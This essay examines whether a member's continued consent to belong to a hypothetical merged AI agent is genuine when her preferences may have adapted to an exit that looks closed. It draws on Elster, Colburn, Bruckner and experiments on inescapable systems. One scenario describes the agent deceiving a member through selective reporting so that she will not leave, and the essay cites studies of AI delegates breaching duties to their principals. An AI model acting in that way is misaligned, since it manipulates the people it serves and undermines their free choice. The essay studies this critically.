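# Adaptive preferences and continued consent to membership in a merged AI agent

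## Personal AI delegates, merged agents and the wish to leave

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that represents one person, its principal. It searches, bargains and signs on that person's behalf, within limits the person sets. Several delegates that act together under an agreement form a coalition. The closest coalition is a full merger, in which one merged agent replaces the delegates and pursues a combined objective for all their principals, who become its members.

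A merged agent of this sort could come to decide much of what a member sees and can choose, which raises a problem about consent. People sometimes stop wanting things that are, or seem, unavailable, and philosophers call the wants that result adaptive preferences. If a member came to think she would lose a lot by leaving, or gain nothing, she might stop wanting to leave, and it is unclear whether her agreement to stay would then be genuine. As far as public sources show, nobody has built such an agent. Arguments about it draw on philosophy, formal models, psychology experiments and studies of existing AI systems, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

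### What delegates do now

Delegates that act for a single person are already in use. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes Pine AI, a service that handles phone disputes for its users, including bill negotiations and subscription cancellations. Economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for human principals.

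The agents vary in how well they shop for people. Jeff John Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reported a test in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time overall, and the best two succeeded 82% of the time. The simulated shoppers volunteered only some of their needs, and many agents failed to draw out the rest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without a human approving any of them.

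An AI delegate can close a deal and still fail the person it represents. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Zongmin Liu (2026) built a negotiation test around the duties that agency law places on a human agent, such as keeping the principal's confidences and staying within the authority granted. Across 17 models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. Liu tested only models with downloadable weights and switched off or limited their reasoning, so the best products would probably do better.

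The nearest thing to a merged agent is a single assistant that serves several people at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in that role and found that even leading ones often lost track of whose instructions had priority when users' aims conflicted. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), systems in which agents deal with each other as equals are "still in their infancy", and agents have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

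### Why delegates might merge

In *trade or merge?*, a short post to a mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for two corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but must pay to supervise managers who have interests of their own. Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice but could merge with little need for supervision. They could build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions (which score outcomes by how much an agent values them) and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new agent only once, while building it.

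Merging becomes more attractive as the number of delegates grows. Five thousand delegates that dealt with each other in pairs would have almost 12.5 million relationships to manage. A merged agent has none of these, and no partner who might break a promise. It can also buy in bulk and pool what its members know.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum post, objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, in which case talk of merging them means little more than it would for humans. That seems a fair objection to the mechanism, though delegates could still write down a joint objective and give it to a new agent. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) points out that an AI whose human can shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that lacks the same feature. If that is right, a principal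 may have to give up the power to recall a delegate at will in order to join, or at least hold that power on the same terms as everyone else.

### Ana and the wetland

In an invented example, Ana's delegate joins a merged agent that runs the finances and public dealings of 5,000 households. She joins partly to protect a wetland near her home, since an agent representing that many households should have more influence with planners than she does alone. Three years later, the merged agent drops the households' objection to a development on the wetland in exchange for cheaper energy for every household. Ana considers leaving. A year after that she says she wants to stay, and the question is what happened during that year.

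The trade itself needs no malfunction to explain it. The simplest combined objective is

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

where u1 measures how well an outcome serves the first member, w1 is the weight the agreement gives that member, and so on up to the nth. Suppose there are only two members, Ana and Ben, with a weight of one half each, and give the outcomes some made-up scores.

| | Ana's score | Ben's score | U |
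|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wetland | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Trade it away | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The total rises from 7 to 8, so the merged agent makes the trade, and Ana drops from 10 to 2. With 5,000 equally weighted members, gains of more than about 0.0016 points each for the other 4,999 would outweigh Ana's loss of 8 points. A slightly lower energy bill might well provide that much.

Ana could have asked for a hard constraint. The version of the formula that Yang and colleagues use maximises a weighted sum subject to such constraints, for instance that the agent may reveal private information only to people with permission to see it. The agent must satisfy a constraint however much it could gain by breaking it. "Never give up the wetland" could have been one if the other households had agreed. Ana's wish was instead a term of u1, so large enough gains elsewhere in the sum could outweigh it.

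It also doesn't follow that she was foolish to join. She may lose on the wetland but come out ahead across all the decisions about insurance, tax and energy. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that a bargain can look excellent to both parties beforehand and still leave one of them with nothing. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, but if the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets none.

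Critch and Russell prove a general result behind the example. An agent's policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. When the principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would bring, such an agent can maximise a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as the economist John Harsanyi had shown. When their beliefs differ, the relative weights have to shift over time towards the principals whose predictions fit what the agent observes. So Ana's weight might be smaller in year three than on the day she joined, only because her delegate brought in worse forecasts than Ben's did, even though the merged agent had kept to the agreement throughout. The result assumes that the principals all know the policy they are choosing, a condition that 5,000 households seem unlikely to meet.

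### Leaving, and agreeing to stay

Ana can leave a loose coalition by telling her delegate to stop cooperating with the others. After a full merger of the kind Dai defined, she has no delegate to recall, because its information and assets have gone into the new agent. She would have to start a new delegate, teach it what she cares about, and extract her share of the money and contracts that the merged agent has managed jointly for years. The teaching alone would take real effort. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each one, and an agent's ranking of the books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

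The new delegate would then face the merged agent as an outsider, and the merged agent would have a great deal of information about Ana. Liu's experiment suggests how much that could hurt her. A careful rule-based negotiator captured on average 0.70 of the possible gain above its principal's minimum. When Liu added only a sentence disclosing that minimum, the figure fell to 0.00. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploited the disclosure more fully than today's language models tend to. But Ana's former agent would already have her minimum on file, even if she never disclosed it by accident.

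Leaving is therefore in Ana's feasible set, meaning the options she can actually take or believes she can take, only at a price, and the merged agent affects both the price and her beliefs about it. It may control three things:

- the options offered to her, such as whether a departing household can keep its energy contract;
- the information shown to her, such as how earlier leavers have fared;
- the advice given to her when she asks whether she should go.

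An agent that does a lot of work has to select what to report, even if it intends no deceit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. People also do not reliably notice when an agent has served them poorly. Anthropic secretly ran versions of its Project Deal market that randomly assigned participants a strong or a weak model. The weak model sold a broken bicycle for $38, and the strong one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Yet participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.06 for the weak model and 4.05 for the strong one on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint. This was a small pilot among willing colleagues, with little money at stake, but it is reason enough to be wary of reading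 much into a member's report that she is satisfied.

Ana's agreement to join and her agreement to remain are separate acts, and the second needs its own assessment. She agreed to join before the merged agent could shape what she knew or wanted. That agreement cannot simply stand in for continued consent, meaning her ongoing agreement to belong, because the wetland deal changed what she was agreeing to. By the fourth year she knows more and still agrees to belong, but this may not settle the matter, because the merged agent has long selected her options, her news and her advice.

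Liu's test raises a smaller version of the same issue. In 30% of the situations, the simulated principal raises the minimum acceptable terms partway through the negotiation, and an agreement that satisfies the old limit but not the new one counts as a breach. Giving priority to the latest instruction is sensible in a refund dispute, where nobody suspects the agent of having produced that instruction. The difficulty in Ana's case is that the agent may have done so. She may say she wants to stay because she has learned that the wetland was already dying, because she has come to care more about her neighbours' heating bills, or because she has stopped thinking about a departure that looked hopeless.

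### Kulveit's doubts about individual representatives

Jan Kulveit (2025) argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a faithful AI delegate would help at the margin but would not solve the main problem, gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) used this term in the conference paper *Position* for a process in which step-by-step improvements in AI weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover.

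Kulveit's first reason is that corporations and states also pursue goals, and it would be strange if individuals got AI representatives and these bodies did not. If everyone gets them, the richer parties will run more capable ones. Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can, but Kulveit argues that companies still rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them, and that this chance shrinks once a cheap personal model faces an expensive corporate one. Companies can also design their AIs to work together, while delegates with thousands of different principals may struggle to coordinate.

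Kulveit presents this as a bet and says we still lack a theory of bargaining between unequal AIs. Project Deal offers modest support. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Merging looks like a natural response to the problem, since a merged agent for 5,000 households can afford better models than Ana can and removes the need to coordinate separate agents.

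It does not address the second reason, which Kulveit mentioned only briefly, pointing to a later post. Kulveit remarked that nearly all purely economic proposals against disempowerment leave out where human preferences come from. They deal with whether people will have the means to get what they want, and take the wants as given. The weighted sum above also takes wants as given, since u1 is an input, and nothing in the formula prevents the merged agent from raising U by changing what Ana values.

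*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) takes the point further by comparing people who deal with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can usually change what the child wants. Sometimes they coerce or manipulate her, but often they just point out consequences or introduce her to something new. Kulveit offers the comparison as an aid to intuition, and it is limited, because adults have settled values and can check their views with other adults. But it shows that the means of changing someone's preferences can be ordinary. If the merged agent truthfully told Ana what cheaper energy had done for the poorest households, it would be doing what good parents and good friends do. But the agent would also have traded away her wetland, and it would be choosing which facts she heard about the trade.

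## Sour grapes: how wants adjust to options that seem closed

Ana's wants could also change without anyone telling her anything about the wetland. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour, and Ana might likewise decide that leaving was never worth the trouble. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, gave the best-known account of this process in the essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), and a slightly different version became a chapter of the book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The essay is about social justice and relies on conceptual argument and examples from history and psychology, so it offers little evidence of how often the process happens.

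### How the fox stops wanting the grapes

The process begins when someone believes an option is closed. Suppose Ana hears that departing households lose their energy contracts and that training a new delegate takes a year, and she concludes that she can't realistically leave. She still wants to, and it is unpleasant to want something you think you can't have. Elster suggests that people relieve this tension through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which they change their attitudes so that they clash less. This works like a drive, and Ana neither chooses nor notices it. She comes to think less of leaving, telling herself that running her own delegate would be a chore and that the wetland was mostly mud anyway. When a friend asks whether she feels trapped, she sincerely says no.

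Ana's wants respond to what she believes about leaving, so they might adapt even if she could leave easily but thought she couldn't. Elster points out that people can also misjudge how closed an option is. In societies where few people rise, most tend to expect no chance of rising, so they scale back their wants further than their real prospects justify. Ana could make the same mistake if only a few households left each year.

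According to Elster, adaptation also tends to overshoot, and it tends to lower people's opinion of what they can't have more than it raises their opinion of what they can. A man in a disappointing marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down instead of learning to appreciate his wife.

Ana has not adapted if she only judges that leaving would be too burdensome. She may still want to leave, and would if it became easier. Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) makes this distinction between a person who stops pursuing something because it is too expensive and one who no longer prefers it. Asking members in a survey only whether they intended to stay would miss the difference.

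Adaptation also differs from wishful thinking, which distorts how people see their situation but not what they value. In Elster's example, a worker who fails to get a promotion may tell himself that his bosses fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation. The two are easy to confuse, and the fox is a poor example of adaptation because it seems to get a fact about the grapes wrong.

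### Why satisfied wants make a poor measure of justice

Utilitarianism holds that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Elster was criticizing the versions that measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, since it thinks they are sour. But it thinks so only because it can't have them, so using its opinion to justify keeping them from it would be circular.

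The same thing can happen with Ana's scores. Suppose she rates life outside the merged agent at 10 and life inside it at 6, so her loss from being unable to leave is 4. After a year of believing that she can't leave, she rates life outside at 5 and life inside still at 6. The measured loss is gone, although her life is no better. Her belief that she couldn't leave lowered her score for life outside, so if the merged agent used these scores to decide whether to make leaving easier, it would find no reason to do so.

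Elster's main illustration is the Industrial Revolution. He compares society before industry, with some industry, and with more industry and wider benefits. People's wants grow as industry does, so each state's score depends on whose wants we use to judge it. Elster gives no figures, but these made-up totals fit the assumptions.

| | Total by pre-industrial wants | Total by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
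| Before industry | 10 | 5 |
| Some industry | 8 | 7 |
| More industry | 6 | 9 |

Before industry arrives, people have the society they like best, which they rate 10. Afterwards their wants have changed, and they rate the old society 5 and the present one 7. They would not go back, yet they are less satisfied than before. They also know of something better that they do not have.

An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only the order in which people rank the options, can't recommend either society, because the old wants favour the old society and the new wants favour the new one. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, recommends staying in the old society because it scores 10 and the new one scores 7. Elster finds this unacceptable because the new wants may be a release from adaptive preferences, and it can't be right that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest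 gain in autonomy, meaning roughly the degree to which people's wants are their own. He argues that we would not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either. In a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton gives a simpler version of the ordinal utilitarian's problem. He argues that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their wants to decide what to do.

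Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, thought the example was much too hasty. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences we should compare. Barry also asked why frustrated wants should lower the score at all. If we counted only satisfied wants, someone with many wants could come out ahead even if many went unmet. The first objection doesn't apply to Ana, who is the same person before and after she adapts, but the second does, because the effect of her adaptation on the merged agent's total depends on how the agent calculates her score.

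Elster also concedes that some of the frustration in an industrial society might come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could reasonably disregard. But that part is hard to identify. *The American Soldier*, an American wartime study, found that soldiers in services with good promotion prospects were more frustrated with the promotion system than soldiers in services with poor ones. Frequent promotions may have inflated their hopes. Elster suggests that they may instead have stopped suppressing their wish for promotion once it became common and fair enough. If so, a merged agent that made leaving easier might well hear more complaints from its members, and members who seem very contented could be suppressing a wish to leave.

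### Other ways Ana could come to want to stay

Elster separates adaptation from several processes that resemble it. Learning is probably the closest in practice. The economist Amartya Sen had noted that farm labourers who were reluctant to move to the city for better wages might find that their tastes changed after the move. Elster asks whether a labourer who ended up preferring the city would have found out what city life is like or just got used to it.

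Elster tells the two apart by asking what would happen if the man went back. If he has only adapted, he will prefer the countryside again once he lives there, but if he has learned something, returning will not by itself undo what he learned. Likewise, an easy and obvious way out might change Ana's mind if she wants to stay because leaving looked hopeless, but it should not if she wants to stay because she discovered that the wetland was already dying.

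Elster says this is not a strict test. Addictions can be irreversible too, though they aren't a form of learning, and what people learn can fade or be overturned by further learning. Still, when preferences reverse with circumstances, we can't use them to judge where people would be better off. For example, people may prefer the city when they live in the city and the countryside when they live there. Similarly, Ana's contentment inside the merged agent wouldn't show whether she was better off there if she would have been just as contented outside it.

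Breakey has a plausible explanation of why sour grapes reverse so quickly. The person never loses the desire, but covers it with dislike and habitually dwells on the object's faults. If a lost lover or a missed promotion becomes available again, the dislike fades and the person admits to having wanted it all along. On this view, Ana would still have wanted to leave at the end of the year, and her report that the wish had gone would be sincere but wrong.

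A second process is precommitment, in which people close off options on purpose. Some couples marry partly so that neither can leave on a whim. Others refuse to marry, to be sure they stay together out of love and not because leaving is difficult. In precommitment the preference produces the restriction, the reverse of adaptation. If Ana asked for a three-year lock-in when she joined, because she knew she might quit over the first bad deal, then her wish to belong did not come from the lock-in. But Elster warns that a preference that led to a restriction can come to depend on it. So her sensible choice in year one doesn't prove that her wish to stay in year four is unadapted.

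She might also change her wants deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. Stoics and Buddhists recommended it. Ana could tell herself that the wetland is gone, that her anger is making her miserable, and that she would do better to put her energy into the park her neighbours are planning. She would be acting on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Elster thinks this can make people happier without making them less autonomous, though he concedes in the preface to *Sour Grapes* that earlier work overstated how far people can choose their own characters.

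Elster uses "manipulation" to mean that other people deliberately shape someone's wants, and in his 1982 essay he condemns it outright as an attack on autonomy. Adaptation, by contrast, comes from within the person. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster explains the contentment by the relief it brings the subjects.

Some people have the opposite problem and want things because they can't have them. Elster imagines someone who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London. These counteradaptive preferences show that a wish to leave is not automatically more genuine than a wish to stay. Ana might want to leave only because it seems impossible, and lose interest as soon as she can.

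Such preferences can harm the person who has them. Elster borrows an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker about a person who holds two goods and always wants more of whichever is scarcer. Suppose he starts with 0.5 units of one and 1.5 of the other. Someone offers to increase the scarcer good by half if he gives up two thirds of the other, and he accepts. He now has 0.75 units of the first good and 0.5 of the second. The second is now scarcer, so he accepts the same offer with the goods reversed. After three trades his total has fallen from 2 units to 0.625, although each trade looked like an improvement to him at the time. A person who kept leaving and rejoining coalitions, and lost something each time, could ruin herself in a similar way.

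Elster considers these preferences less troubling for ethics than adaptive ones, because a person who loses them gains both autonomy and welfare. Losing an adaptive preference can lower a person's welfare. If Ana learned that she could have left all along, she might be freer but much less happy.

### Elster's two signs that a want is not adapted

Elster could not define an autonomous want, but he did propose ways to rule out adaptation, one of which is to check whether the person is free to do otherwise. If Ana wants to stay, and knows she is free either to stay or to leave, then necessity cannot have produced her wish. Other bad influences might have, so the test rules out only adaptation. It also works best when a person is either free or not. Ana can leave only by giving something up, and Elster's test sets no limit on how much she could have to give up and still count as free to leave.

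The things people want but can't get provide weaker evidence. Someone who openly wants many things beyond her reach probably doesn't adjust her wants to fit her options. If Ana still complains about the energy tariff she can't change and the planning decision she can't reverse, her wish to stay is a little more credible.

The other proposal, which Elster calls tentative, concerns how a person's rankings change when her options do. Write x P1 y to mean that she strictly prefers x to y when her feasible set is S1, and x P2 y for the same preference when it is S2. Her preferences meet the condition if there are no options x and y for which

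x P1 y and y P2 x.

She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to care about differences she used to ignore, but she may not reverse a strict preference. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before it gave up on the grapes, it has no reason to prefer strawberries afterward.

Suppose Ana once preferred joining a smaller coalition to running her own delegate, and preferred both to staying, but both exits now look closed. If she no longer minds which of the three she has, she meets the condition, and Elster would see something like the Stoic ideal. If she now ranks staying first, her own delegate second and the smaller coalition last, she fails it. The switch between the last two is especially odd, because both look equally unavailable and that gives her no reason to reorder them. But ordinary learning can also reverse a ranking, and she might have found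 out that the smaller coalition was badly run. The condition can therefore help only once we know that she hasn't learned anything relevant.

### Colburn on what makes adaptation bad

Elster disapproves of adaptation and approves of character planning, although both change a person's wants to suit her limits, so he needs a clear distinction between them. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn argues that Elster never provides one, and considers and rejects three possible distinctions.

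Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process, but this doesn't distinguish it from character planning, which also has causes. Elster also says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, which suggests that the problem is a lack of awareness. That would make too many wants a problem, since hunger and tiredness give us wants that we never consciously form, and we don't usually think these threaten our autonomy.

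The third way to draw the line looks more promising. It would be that drives shape our wants in adaptation, while higher-order preferences shape them in character planning. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but her higher-order wish to have only obedient desires suppresses her reluctance. Drawing the line this way counts her as planning her character, yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

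Colburn finds a deeper problem behind all three. In the book, Elster treats autonomy as whatever is left after removing the wants produced by irrational processes. We then need to know which processes are irrational before we know what autonomy is, so autonomy can't explain why adaptation is bad.

Colburn therefore starts with a definition. People are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, a person must meet two conditions:

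- Endorsement: if she reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some of those things valuable. She need not actually have done the reflecting.
- Independence: her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that undermine the claim that she is deciding for herself.

The second condition is vague, and Colburn makes it more precise with the idea of covert influence. A covert influence is a cause of a preference that could not explain the preference if the person were aware of the cause. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. In the interval, the audience want ice cream and suppose they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they cannot go on sincerely wanting it just because of them. They may find they have good reasons to want ice cream anyway, or they may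 come to see the desire as a craving they would rather not have.

Likewise, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if it saw that its only reason for believing so is that they are out of reach. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and that character planning never is, since character planners know what they are doing and why.

This allows for a lot of ordinary forgetting. Ana may care more about her neighbours' heating bills because of a conversation she no longer remembers. If someone reminded her of it, she could say, "Yes, that's what convinced me", and the explanation would still hold. It is harder to imagine her saying, "Yes, I think leaving is worthless because I can't do it".

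A reviewer of Colburn's paper raised a case that could easily arise with a merged agent. A person who fails to change her own wants might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it for her. Colburn seems willing to count this as character planning, because the person makes the crucial decision openly even if the expert's methods are hidden. So Ana could ask the merged agent to help her stop minding about the wetland, and the result might be a planned change. But the agent may gain from her staying, and if it also removed her wish to leave, she would not have planned that part.

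Colburn acknowledges that someone who understands autonomy differently, or does not think it important, has no reason to accept the repair. Freedom from covert influence is also only a necessary condition of independence, so a preference could be free of such influence and still not be independent for some other reason.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that the fault lies in people's reasoning, so its account does not depend on a theory of autonomy. The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds that if an adaptive preference is bad, something other than the adaptation must make it so. The article argues against him that some adaptations contain a specific error. If you can't buy the car you want, that is a good reason to buy another one, but not to decide that fuel economy matters less than a handsome interior when your commute is as long as ever. Similarly, if Ana thinks she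 can't leave, she can sensibly stop planning to, but she makes the error if she concludes for that reason that a delegate of her own would have served her badly.

### Bruckner's defence

Most of us acquire a taste for what we can get and lose our taste for what we can't. In the *London Review of Books*, Barry asked Elster why this should be irrational and not just lucky. The fox may be irrational, but perhaps only because it deludes itself about the grapes.

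Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences along similar lines. According to Breakey, his central idea is that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, even if she didn't acquire it autonomously, provided that she could autonomously keep it. Breakey's own example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even though her love of tennis had bad origins.

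In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner replied that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences that covert influences produce. Part of the dispute concerns two meanings of "reason". The hidden frames may be the reason someone started to want ice cream, in the sense of a cause, while the taste of ice cream is the reason that justifies wanting it. What caused a preference may also differ from what sustains it now. Bruckner thinks that Colburn's discussion may conflate such things, and sees signs that Colburn would accept an added condition about whether the person would repudiate the preference.

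That would bring the two fairly close. In a note to the reply, Bruckner says that a revised defence would state more explicitly that people must reflect on how a preference was formed as well as on what it is a preference for. If Ana reflected only on cheap energy and good service, she might happily endorse her wish to stay. Under the revised test, she would also have to consider that the wish appeared only after leaving came to look impossible.

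I think Bruckner's defence succeeds against anyone who would dismiss Ana's agreement merely because it adapted to her options.

It gives less support to the claim that adapted wants are generally sound, because a wish that she would disown on learning its history fails both his test and Colburn's. His test also depends on what she would think if she reflected properly, and in Ana's case the merged agent supplies much of what she would reflect on.

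Elster's argument about justice still holds too. Breakey, who is sympathetic to adaptation, holds that adapted preferences can give a person good reasons to grant or refuse consent over her own life but are a poor basis for distributing opportunities to others. Ana may have been wise to stop wanting to leave, given what she believed about her chances, but that doesn't make leaving undesirable for people in different circumstances. So even if her agreement to stay is valid, the merged agent could not cite her contentment as a reason to make leaving harder for the other 4,999 households.

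### When the merged agent closes the exit on purpose

Suppose Ana's household belongs to a merged agent that signed ten-year energy contracts because they were cheap. The contracts also make it expensive for a household to leave, though nobody intended this. Ana decides that she can't leave, and after some months she comes to think she wouldn't have enjoyed independence anyway. Her change of mind is a case of sour grapes, even though nobody manipulated her.

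In the other version, the contracts are short and leaving is fairly easy, but the merged agent would lose bargaining power if households left. When Ana asks about leaving, the agent tells her about two households that left and lost money, and omits forty that did fine. It doesn't praise membership. She concludes that she can't afford to leave and, without further persuasion, comes to prefer staying.

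In Elster's terms, the agent in this second case manipulated Ana's belief about her feasible set, and she then adapted her wants to that belief. The agent need not have aimed to change her wants, since a reluctant member adds as much bargaining power as a glad one. Elster doubted whether rulers can produce contentment on purpose, but that doubt does not apply here because the agent only has to make leaving look impossible.

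The parts should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. A rule against misleading members would prevent the second version but do nothing about the first, where everything Ana heard was true. Shorter contracts would help only in the first version, because the contracts in the second were already short. If the agent stopped misleading people, Ana might still want to stay until somebody told her about the forty households.

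On Elster's account, Ana's wish to stay has the same flaw in both versions, since it exists because leaving looked impossible. Bruckner's test could distinguish the two versions. If Ana learned the whole story, she might not mind a long contract that saved everyone money and decide she is happy where she is, but she would probably feel differently about the forty households.

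## Experiments on people who cannot leave or cannot change their minds

If Elster is right about sour grapes, Ana should come to like membership more once leaving looks hopeless. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by telling people that they can't easily leave a place, or can't undo a choice, and then measuring their attitudes. People sometimes come to like their situation more, but they can also end up wanting what they can't have even more.

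### Telling people that their country is hard to leave

The experiments in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) are the closest to Ana's case. In one, half of the 28 Canadian women taking part read that leaving Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read that male graduates' starting salaries were 20% higher than female graduates', and rated possible explanations for the gap.

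*Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (Laurin, 2008), a master's thesis, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. On a nine-point scale, women who thought leaving was hard rated "genuine differences between men and women" as an explanation at 5.23 on average, compared with 3.07 among women who thought leaving was easy. They rated unfairness lower as an explanation, at 5.15 compared with 6.43, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The first difference is about one standard deviation, which is very large for the effect of reading a paragraph. But with only about 14 women in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations.

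Laurin also tested 26 men. They believed the paragraph too, but it did not change how they explained the pay gap. Laurin interprets this to mean that unfairness threatens people, and so gives them a motive to explain it away, only if they might suffer from it and can't escape it.

Laurin tested whether the women had simply inferred that a country people rarely leave must be fair. She had 62 women read that either Canada or Germany was hard to leave, then explain a pay gap in one of the two countries. Women explaining the Canadian gap blamed unfairness less if they had read about Canada than if they had read about Germany (5.50 versus 6.75). For the German gap, the paragraph they had read made no reliable difference. If the women had been inferring fairness, reading about Germany should have made the German gap look fairer.

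The effect also appeared on matters unrelated to emigration or pay. Laurin asked 35 students how strongly they supported programmes such as soup kitchens and job training, on the theory that people who defend the status quo see less need for them. Support averaged 5.35 out of 7 among students who had read that leaving was hard, and 6.00 among the others. In the 2010 paper, the researchers found a similar effect when the system was the participants' own university, which is closer to an organisation that Ana could join and quit.

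These results suggest that Ana might start making excuses for the wetland deal once she thinks she is stuck. She might decide, for instance, that the planners would have approved the development anyway. But the experiments measured how far people defended a system, not how much they wanted to leave it, so Ana could make excuses for the deal and still want to leave.

### Choices that people can't take back

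In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like a choice more when it is final. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs, and each student printed two and gave one up. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and others could not. Over those days, the students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could. The effect was fairly large (a correlation of 0.45), but the study had only 25 students.

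Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student from the analysis, so the difference came from having the option to swap rather than from using it. The difference had not clearly faded when the students answered again about eleven days after choosing, by which time nobody could swap.

The students knew before they chose whether the choice would be final, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment to rule this out. Students ranked nine art posters, chose between copies of their third and fourth favourites, and only then learned whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, the chosen poster had risen by an average of 0.71 places among the 14 students who couldn't exchange it and had barely moved among the 15 who could.

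Gilbert and Ebert suggest this happens because people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and adjust their feelings only if they can't. Someone who can still return a small sports car keeps wondering whether it is too cramped, while an owner who can't return it decides that it feels like a space capsule. If Ana could leave the merged agent in any month, she would have a reason to keep checking whether it was serving her well, so she would probably be a more critical member even if she never left.

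People don't seem to expect this. Other students predicted that having a final choice would make no difference to how they felt about their print or poster. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to another 89 students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster. So a merged agent could not conclude that locked-in members would have chosen to be locked in, even if it found that they were more satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert also point out that being able to change your mind is especially valuable when you know little about an option and could be making a dreadful mistake. Both conditions apply much more to joining a merged agent than to choosing a poster.

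The psychologist David Myers noted that as divorce became more acceptable in America, average satisfaction among couples who stayed married fell every year for 25 years. It should have risen, because the unhappiest couples could now leave. Perhaps easier divorce made every marriage feel provisional, but so much else changed in that period that the decline is weak evidence for that.

### When a restriction makes people want to leave more

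Restricting an option can also make people want it more. Psychologists attribute this to reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened. In a 1966 experiment, people wanted a record more after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people accept a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it is not. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Students told the change was certain liked it more than the first group did, and students told it was only likely liked it less. The two effects were about equally strong and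 were concentrated among people who drove a lot. People who rarely drove showed neither.

A second experiment, with 258 Americans, used a ban on phoning while driving. People who thought an American ban was certain rated using a phone at the wheel as less important to them than a comparison group did. Those who thought officials might still reject the ban rated phone use as more important. The results were similar whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or "reasonable", so even a small chance seems to be enough to make people resist. A ban in India had no clear effect on how the Americans felt.

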